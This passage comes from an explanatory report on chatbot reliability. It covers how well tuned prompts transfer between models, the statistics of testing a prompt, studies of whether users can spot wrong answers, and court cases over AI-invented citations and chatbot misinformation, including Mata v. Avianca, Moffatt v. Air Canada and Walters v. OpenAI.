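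The paper concludes that each prompt works best on the model it was made for, but Llama did six points better with the larger model's prompt than with its own. A very small model may be unable to follow a long or complicated prompt that a medium-sized model can benefit from.

Whether a tuned prompt works on another model also seems to depend on what the tuning changed. *APO-DD* (2026) used Qwen3.5-9B to tune prompts for sorting group chat messages into separate conversations, then tested them on Gemma-4-12B. With Gemma, the improved task instructions still beat the original prompt in all but one setup, where they tied. A new chat layout that had consistently helped Qwen mostly did worse than the original with Gemma. This is one small comparison, but it fits Sclar and colleagues' finding that good layouts are specific to a model.

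Shortening a prompt can also make it more specific to one model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the worked examples in prompts as far as possible for each model. Most of the shortened prompts still worked on other models, but one made for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five others.

### Short answers and false premises

Asking a model to "keep it brief" can save time, but it can also make the model more likely to repeat false information. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found this in *Phare*, a set of safety tests from the company Giskard.

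The test consisted of serious-sounding questions in English, French and Spanish about stories from satirical websites such as The Onion. One was about which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A model passed if it didn't present the invented story as fact. Each of 17 models received 876 prompts, about half with a neutral instruction and half with one such as "answer the question in a few words".

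Asking for short answers significantly lowered the scores of 11 of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by up to 20%. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini showed no clear change. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave no room for the explanation needed to reject a false claim. For example, a model can answer the question about elite units with the single word "Italy", but it needs a sentence to point out that the plan is a joke.

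In Moon's experiments, asking for a short reply also made small models abstain less often. A user could ask the model to answer briefly and correct any mistake in the question, though Le Jeune and colleagues did not test that wording.

The user's own confidence had a similar effect. In a separate test, 10 of the 17 models became significantly worse at rejecting false claims when the user sounded sure ("I firmly believe that ...") instead of unsure ("Could it be true that ..."). The largest drop was 15%.

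The models in these tests are now old, but newer ones have the same underlying weakness. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) compares GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with versions about 18 months older and finds little or no improvement in resisting false information. Reasoning models were better at refuting a false claim that the user stated openly, but no better at noticing one hidden in a question. The comparison does not report results for short answers separately, so how much brevity harms newer models' answers remains uncertain.

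### A general skill or a local result

One way to read this evidence is that prompting is a skill whose principles apply widely. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* compares it to building spreadsheets in the early days of the personal computer, when the user's ability could determine how useful the tool was. If so, a good principle should help on most models and tasks, though by different amounts.

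The second view is that a gain from prompting is specific to the model, task and questions that produced it. If so, the same instructions would help one model and hurt another, and users would have to measure again after every change. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, leans toward this view when it describes language models as "being cajoled, not programmed".

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes prompt engineering from prompt science. Prompt engineering means tuning a prompt for one model, task and set of questions, without claiming anything further. Prompt science means looking for regularities that a later experiment could disprove, such as "let's think step by step" improving accuracy in mathematics.

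The effects of politeness, threats, expert roles and layout reversed between models, wordings or runs, which fits the view that a prompt's effect is specific to the setting where it was tested. Instructions that change what the model does have carried over more consistently. Step-by-step reasoning helped with mathematics in many older models, permission to say "I don't know" made all three models in the main I-CALM test abstain more, and APO-DD's task instructions mostly still worked on another model.

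Even there, only the direction of the effect was predictable. The plain permission to abstain affected Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only moderately but left Llama 3 8B answering almost nothing. A sound principle can also become redundant, as "think step by step" did once developers had trained their models to reason without being asked. General principles therefore help in choosing which prompts to try, but only a test on the model in use can show whether a prompt still helps and by how much.

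### How to test a prompt

A user or organization can run such a test with its own questions. The questions should resemble those people will ask, range from easy to hard, and have answers that someone has confirmed. If the prompt must also handle false premises or unanswerable requests, the sample should include some of those.

A test should compare the prompt with the same question asked without any special prompt. Almost any prompt looks good against a baseline that forbids reasoning or that nobody would use. The model should get each question several times with and without the prompt, in a new chat each time. It helps to count the questions it gets right at three thresholds, as Meincke and colleagues did in their chain-of-thought report: every time, at least 90% of the time, and more than half the time. Whoever marks the answers should accept the right meaning in any wording, preferably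 without knowing which prompt produced it. It also helps to record wrong answers, abstentions and length separately, since a prompt can improve one and worsen another.

For each question, subtract the share of right answers without the prompt from the share with it. A question that goes from three right out of five to five out of five has a difference of 0.4. The average of these differences is the estimated gain, and its margin of error is roughly

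1.96 × s / √N,

where *N* is the number of questions and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. Cai and colleagues used nearly the same formula. If the margin is larger than the gain, the result is compatible with no effect.

The number of questions needed to detect a gain *g* is approximately

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / g².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. For five points, *g* is 0.05 and *N* is about 3,136 × *s*². The value of *s*² depends on how much the prompt's true effect varies between questions and on the luck of individual tries:

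s² = v + 2u / k.

Here *v* is the variance of the true effect between questions, *k* is the number of tries under each prompt, and *u* is the average of p × (1 − p), where *p* is the chance of a right answer on one try. Suppose that the true effect has a standard deviation of 20 points, so *v* is 0.04, and that *u* is 0.10.

| Tries per question under each prompt | Questions needed to detect a five-point gain | Total answers to collect |
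|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 750 | 1,500 |
| 5 | about 250 | 2,500 |
| 10 | about 190 | 3,800 |
| 25 | about 150 | 7,500 |

More tries per question reduce the number of questions needed, but never below about 125 in this example, because repetition can't show how the prompt affects questions outside the sample. Five tries are a reasonable compromise if confirmed answers are hard to obtain, but if they are plentiful, one try on more questions uses less computation. Giving each prompt a different set of questions is much less efficient, and would take about 1,250 questions per prompt to detect a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% on single tries.

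The first Wharton report gives a rough check on these numbers. It used 198 questions, and its margins of error for comparing two prompts were mostly between 4 and 6 points. A test with a 5-point margin has only about an even chance of detecting a 5-point gain, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 400 questions.

Few people have 250 questions with confirmed answers. Under the same assumptions, a user with 50 questions and five tries at each can detect a gain of about 11 points. That is enough to notice that a prompt makes a model abstain on half of the questions, but not to tell whether a request works better with or without "please".

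Choosing the best of many prompts by their scores on the same questions can also mislead. If 20 equally good prompts are each tested once on 50 questions, the highest score will on average be about 8 points above the group's average, again under these assumptions. The chosen prompt therefore needs a second test on questions that weren't used to choose it.

Developers who call a model through software can often specify an exact version, which keeps their test of a prompt valid until they switch. Users of a chat product usually can't, so they should keep their test questions and rerun them when the product changes models.

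## Whether users can tell when an answer is wrong

Testing a prompt requires questions with confirmed answers, which most people who use a chatbot don't have. They read the reply and judge whether it seems right. In experiments where people couldn't look up the answer, they did only slightly better than chance, and the reply's length and tone affected their judgment.

### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. The researchers collected the data in 2024, so the models are old: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the web before it answers.

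Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

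The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used one of the models. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses, at most two per person.

When the models received the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, which had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a share of up to about 48%. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People did so about 43% of the time, with no clear difference between those who had a chatbot and those who didn't.

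The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% overstates what the users got wrong, because the models working alone received a description written by doctors, which no patient has. The comparison with the control group is fairer, and it showed no benefit from using the chatbots.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often each model had mentioned a relevant condition to its user.

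| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In roughly three out of ten conversations, the user never saw a relevant condition to accept or reject. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later. One user given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

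Two users described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in similar words. The first got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the second got advice to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present the two answers as an example of inconsistency, but the missing detail may explain much of the difference.

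The larger loss came afterwards, when users wrote their final responses. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than half as many final responses contained one. Users saw an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. They listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their selection was hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. The scoring did not penalize extra wrong conditions, so a participant who copied down everything the model suggested would have scored about twice as high.

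People had some sense of when they were wrong, since they tended to be more confident when they had chosen the right course of action. But those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, even though they had been no better at choosing a course of action and worse at identifying the conditions.

Participants were healthy people paid to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less fully. Newer models may also ask better questions. A user could add "ask me for anything you need before you answer" to a prompt, which addresses the first loss but not the second, though Bean and colleagues did not test this. Developers can't easily test it with simulated patients either. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores on the ten scenarios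 did not predict which ones real people would find hard.

### Fluent and friendly answers

People who can't judge the content of an answer may judge how it sounds. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarizes an experiment in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The equal ratings suggest that the fluent wording made up for the errors.

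In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar varied only the style of the answers. They had 477 people put a health question to what they believed was a new AI assistant. It always gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who got a highly conversational version found it more credible than those who got a less conversational one. The researchers attribute this to conversational replies suppressing the usual belief that machines are mechanical and lack judgment.

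A warm tone had a similar effect on factual questions in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). The 199 participants answered six questions with help from GPT-4.1, which was right on three and wrong on three. For half of the participants, the prompt told the model to be warm and friendly and to use emojis. Those participants agreed with the model's wrong answers more often. Their accuracy on these questions was not clearly lower, perhaps because people who reject one wrong option can still pick another wrong one.

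### The model's confidence and the reader's

A model's own probabilities contain some information about which answers are wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how much of this information reaches readers. They compared the probability a model gave its answer with the probability readers gave the same answer. Readers saw the question and the model's explanation, but not its probability. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and 301 people took part in the main experiments.

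The researchers scored how well the models' probabilities and readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale that Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy, where guessing gives 50%. The models' probabilities scored 75–78%, but readers' estimates scored only 59–60%. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, each explanation came in three lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer. But longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, a difference that could be due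 to chance.

In the same experiment, prompts told the model to say it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the probability it assigned to its answer, and readers' confidence closely followed the wording. To simulate a chatbot that expresses its confidence accurately, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched that probability. Readers' confidence in these cases was more accurate than with the default explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

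This is the best evidence that expressed uncertainty can help. Even so, readers of the matched explanations did not choose the right answer more often. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps someone who can look it up or ask an expert, but these readers had only their own knowledge.

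Chat users can't get the honest version just by asking for it, because the simulation used probabilities that chatbots don't display, and the confidence that models state in words can differ from their actual accuracy, by 15 to 50 percentage points in the I-CALM tests. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which, even with well-calibrated confidence, a model with a 25% error rate would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to lower that rate to 5%.

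### Whether reasoning helps readers catch errors

Many chatbots now show a summary of their reasoning, and users can ask any of them to justify an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such explanations help people judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves, when they know enough to follow the explanation. They gave high school graduates eight difficult math, physics and chemistry problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

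The first of five groups of 25 people saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer. The second column is calculated from the published accuracy and the first column.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
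|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Reasoning and one-sided explanations raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2 to 5, so Palod and colleagues are a little too harsh in concluding that they persuade people without informing them. "False trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%, against 41–44% in the other groups. The researchers attribute that group's result to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but participants in every group had that limitation.

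Arguments for and against did best, and were the only addition that clearly helped people reject wrong answers while also helping them accept right ones. But each group had only about 200 judgments, so chance alone could produce a difference of 10 points in the last column. A user can easily try this by asking for the best case for and against an answer, but the gain will probably be modest at most.

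In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied which errors people notice in reasoning. They had GPT-4V write step-by-step moral judgments about pictures with short descriptions, then planted one kind of error in some of them. Each of 800 people read one judgment and said whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Readers reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those that skipped an important step, and 15.5% of those with no error.

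Missing steps were the hardest error to catch, and they were also the most common in the unedited reasoning of six models. When the text used phrases such as "definitely" or "without doubt", the odds of reporting an error fell by about two-fifths, which would lower a detection rate of 66% to about 54%. People who agreed with the verdict also reported fewer errors. The question told participants to look for a mistake, so someone reading a chatbot's reply without that instruction would probably miss more.

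### Why impressions are a poor test of a prompt

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, half of the answers were right in every group. Participants judged 57% of them right when they saw the answer alone and 66% when they also saw an argument for it. Someone who compared the prompts "answer the question" and "answer the question and explain why" by how accurate their answers seemed would conclude that the second made the model nine percentage points more accurate, even though the answers had not changed.

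The same bias toward confident answers can turn users against a good prompt. If an instruction makes a model say "I am not sure" more often, readers will trust its answers less, even when they are no worse or the doubt is justified. Users comparing prompts informally would tend to favor one that tells the model to sound certain.

Reading each answer carefully doesn't make up for a weak prompt either. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a reader accepts and rejects them at the rates found in the condition with arguments for and against, which was the best of the five for avoiding wrong answers. The reader would accept about 61 of the 90 right answers and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. The error rate among accepted answers would be about 7% instead of 10%, but the reader would also reject 29 right answers. People would probably reject fewer answers from a model that was usually right,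 but they would also catch fewer errors.

An expert can do better, though only within a narrow field. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a study of poetry workshops about environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had not looked at memory and contained no such figure, but Illingworth noticed only because it was his own paper. He writes that if it had been someone else's, nothing in the summary would have alerted him to the error.

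### Links, search and checking

Outside these experiments, people can usually look things up. Palod and colleagues cite a study of general-knowledge questions by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given links to sources or when the explanation was visibly inconsistent. Showing sources is therefore more promising than asking for a longer justification.

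But many people don't follow the links. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot had web search and was prompted to always give its sources. Participants could also visit any other site, and a browser extension recorded where they went. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened came from the chatbot's links. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none, and this depended more on their general trust in chatbots than on the particular answer.

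Searching the web did not reliably help either, since people who opened more pages were not clearly more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues report that people who consulted another AI tool were more accurate, but the association was clear only when the chatbot was right. So a second tool could reassure people about a right answer without doing much to help them spot a wrong one. The questions were also awkward to look up, for example in what year a country first recognized internet access as a human right.

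Yazan and colleagues also summarize a 2024 medical experiment by Kim and colleagues. Participants who searched the web agreed less blindly with the AI and became more accurate, but overall accuracy was still lower than among people without AI. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching for information about false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

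Chatbots can also have checks built in. Liao and Sundar gave some participants an icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others got a verification button, which some had to click before continuing and some could ignore. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news report, says that the icon alone was not enough. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half did so when it was optional.

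People who choose to click may already be more skeptical, so the results for the voluntary button don't show how much the check itself changed their minds. Every answer in the experiment was also false, so a button that made people doubt everything would have appeared to work just as well as one that lowered trust only in wrong answers, which is what users need.

For claims that matter, Illingworth asks the chatbot for the supporting sentence and checks it in the source, which he says takes about two minutes per figure. He now rarely gets invented references. The usual problem is a real source that supports a weaker claim than the summary makes. For example, the chatbot may present a correlation as a cause. The model can also invent the quoted sentence, so the prompt makes checking faster, but the user still has to open the source.

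### Knowledge of chatbots and knowledge of the subject

Some people are better than others at telling when an answer is wrong. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how well they understood seven terms and ideas related to AI and chatbots. When the chatbot was wrong, people who scored one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly. The odds were about a third lower for each standard deviation increase in how familiar people felt with the question's topic. Feeling familiar with a topic evidently differs from knowing it well enough to catch a mistake, as Illingworth did.

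That result suggests that teaching people about chatbots could help, but the participants who had this knowledge got it before the study and may differ from the others in other ways. Practice with an AI tutor can also make people worse at judging on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, and discussed their judgments with an AI system. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% with its help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. The study is small and concerns news rather than a chatbot's own answers, but it is a reason to test people without the assistant after any such training.

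## Who is held responsible for the error

In early 2023, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for court decisions to support an injury claim against the airline Avianca, and ChatGPT invented them. When he asked whether one was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined Schwartz, his firm, and the colleague who had signed the filing. In two later disputes, an airline had to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed, and OpenAI defeated a lawsuit partly because it had warned users about errors.

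### A lawyer asks whether his cases are real

Schwartz's client said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline replied that the client had sued too late, and Schwartz wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

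In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) quotes several of the prompts. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline, then asked it to "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases". Every request for cases was worded as if they existed.

Avianca's lawyers told the court in March that they couldn't find most of the decisions. In April, Castel ordered the firm to produce them, and it sent excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about being refused a seat on a plane. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz had failed to find the full decision but did not tell the court.

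Schwartz later submitted screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May, Schwartz presented this as a sign that the chatbot had misled him. In June, he said he already suspected the cases were fake when he asked, which was only after Judge Castel had threatened sanctions. Castel took the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

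Castel fined Schwartz, the firm and Peter LoDuca $5,000 jointly. LoDuca had signed the filing without reading any case it cited. Castel also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must check what they file. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, he had to find bad faith, not just careless research. He wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca pointed it out. The fine therefore punished them mainly for continuing to defend the invented cases after clear warnings.

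### Invented cases in court since then

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. At its current pace, the fourth quarter would end with only about 200 cases, so delays in finding new decisions may explain part of the latest drop.

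Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, and it can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain them. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. A separate UK tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

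A nonexistent case is also the easiest kind of legal error to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that shows whether a citation leads to a real case. Someone still has to read the case carefully to find out whether it supports the argument, even when using specialist products. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17–33% in legal research tools that search for documents before answering.

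Most of the people in the database represented themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries in October 2026 and found 885 involving people without a lawyer and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. About a fifth of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Where an entry gave a dollar amount, the median was $3,000.

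Courts in 2026 have often gone further than Castel did. In June, a federal appeals court in *Lnu v. Blanche* fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. The same month, a tribunal ordered a Canadian lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) quotes an expert who called this the highest such figure in the country. According to Vaquill, the judges in *Lnu* and in another appeal, *Fletcher v. Experian*, wrote that the lawyers might have received lighter penalties if they had been more open.

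A court can penalize a lawyer for an error even when it excuses the firm because of its precautions. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After learning that quotations in his brief did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself but did not penalize the firm, which already had a policy on AI use and had given training to over 200 of its staff.

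The federal rule that Castel applied also covers people without a lawyer. It requires an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", which leaves room to expect less of them than of lawyers. A court can't suspend them from practising law, but it can dismiss their case or make them pay the other side's costs. Charlotin's early entries include a 2023 complaint in Maine where the court did both, and an Australian appeal the same year that failed without a fine. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who calls it a scandal that tools have "betrayed" so many people who could not afford a lawyer.

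### An airline answers for its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers and read in its reply that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel.

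In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers decided a claim against the airline for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

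The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another, or know which part to trust. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it owed 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. The decision doesn't show whether the chatbot used a language model, because the airline gave no information about how it worked, but the reasoning would apply either way.

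### Warnings help the developer

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl confirmed the error within about 90 minutes. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

*One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) summarizes the judge's three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. On the first point, the judge relied on OpenAI's repeated warnings and Riehl's own experience with false answers. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT had also told Riehl it could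 not open the link he had given it.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would invent facts. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the judge answered that accepting this argument would make a developer liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently.

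Goldman, a law professor, thinks the claim was so weak that the case offers only limited guidance. He also notes that similar lawsuits are unlikely to succeed if warnings are enough to prevent liability. Tedone expects the reasoning to become harder to defend as people grow used to trusting chatbots, even if the warnings stay the same.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | Who could most easily check | Who deployed the chatbot | Who relied on the answer | Who paid |
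|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | The lawyer using it | OpenAI, for general use | The lawyer | The lawyers and their firm |
| *Moffatt* | The airline | The airline, for its customers | The customer | The airline |
| *Walters* | The journalist, who did | OpenAI, for general use | Nobody | Nobody, since the claim failed |

In both cases that ended in payment, whoever paid was best able to find the error. A lawyer can look up a case, and an airline knows its own fare rules. But the decisions come from different legal systems and concern different issues: a professional's duty to a court, a company's duty to a customer, and harm to a third person's reputation. OpenAI was not a party in *Mata*, so Castel did not have to decide whether it shared the blame.

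None of the three covers an ordinary person who believes a false answer from a general-purpose chatbot and is harmed by it. *Walters* is a poor guide because the judge's reasoning depended on the reader knowing about such errors and not believing the answer.

### What providers' terms ask of users

The providers' terms make users responsible for checking answers. OpenAI's December 2024 consumer terms require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy" before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms say users should not rely on answers "without independently confirming their accuracy", and that an answer can look accurate because it is detailed but still be wrong.

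These clauses apply equally to a lawyer with a legal database and a patient with a headache. They describe the risk correctly, but a user who followed them strictly would have to look up every important answer and would save little time by asking the chatbot first.

### New EU rules on defective software

The judge in *Walters* refused to make a developer liable without fault. The European Union has chosen to impose such liability for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

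An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, provided the injured person shows that this is likely.

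A company can't use a disclaimer in its terms to exclude this liability, and under the Directive's recitals (its explanatory introduction), a warning alone does not make a defective product safe. Courts can still reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, so a user who failed to check the answer could receive less.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so it would not have helped the clients, customers or public figures in the three cases. National law still governs those losses.

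A more likely claim would involve someone who took a harmful dose of a drug on a chatbot's advice. Even then, the outcome is uncertain, and courts will have to settle it. Under the recitals, information is not a product, so a developer could argue that a false sentence is information rather than a defect in the software. The claimant could reply that the software generated the sentence.

### How advice about prompting can shift blame

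Advice to write better prompts can make an error look like the user's fault, because it suggests that a bad answer came from a bad prompt. Guides also include advice to check the answer, and the terms of use make users responsible for doing so. But users did not choose the model's training, usually can't see the developer's standing instructions, and often can't tell which answers are wrong.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), an anthropologist, described a similar pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the technology. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly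 by hand. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, though automation had shaped the emergency and limited their practice in handling one.

Ben Green (2022) extended this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise automated decisions and argued that people generally can't do what these policies expect. The policies can then make a faulty system seem safe and shift responsibility to the person supervising it. Green proposes that an agency have evidence that the oversight works before relying on it.

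The same test can be applied to chatbots. A provider that tells users to check answers should know whether users are able to. The evidence is discouraging for lay users without outside sources, and asking the model to check its own answers often fails, as it did for Schwartz.

### The case for leaving responsibility with users

There are good reasons not to put all the responsibility on developers. Only the user knows what will happen if an answer is wrong. The same question about a medieval king might come from someone settling a bet or from a historian checking a book, and a developer who treated both as high-risk would protect the historian but annoy the person with the bet.

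Professionals also had a duty to check their work long before chatbots existed. Castel compared ChatGPT to the junior lawyers and databases that lawyers already rely on. Nobody would excuse a lawyer for citing a fake case just because an assistant said it was real. If courts excused lawyers who trusted a chatbot, clients and opponents would suffer the consequences instead.

A user who tells the model how sure it must be before answering is choosing how much risk of error to accept. Developers can't make that choice equally well for everyone, because some people want more answers and others want fewer errors.

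This last argument is weaker than it looks. Users can choose a sensible threshold because they know how much harm an error would do, but applying it requires knowing how likely an error is, which the developer can measure much better. Few users state a threshold, and many models follow one poorly. If a user asks for 90% certainty and gets an answer that is 60% likely to be right, the product has not applied the threshold the user chose.

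### Experts and lay users

Schwartz was held responsible for an error he could have caught, so he doesn't fit Elish's description of an operator with little control. He was working outside his usual field, but he knew he could look up a decision by its citation on free websites, and he had already failed to find one of the cases. He didn't need special knowledge of bankruptcy to see that something was wrong.

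A person without a lawyer has much less control. They can use a free tool to check whether a case exists, and it is reasonable to expect this of anyone who has heard of the problem. But they lacked legal skills when they turned to the chatbot, so they may be unable to tell whether the case supports their argument or whether a later court overturned it.

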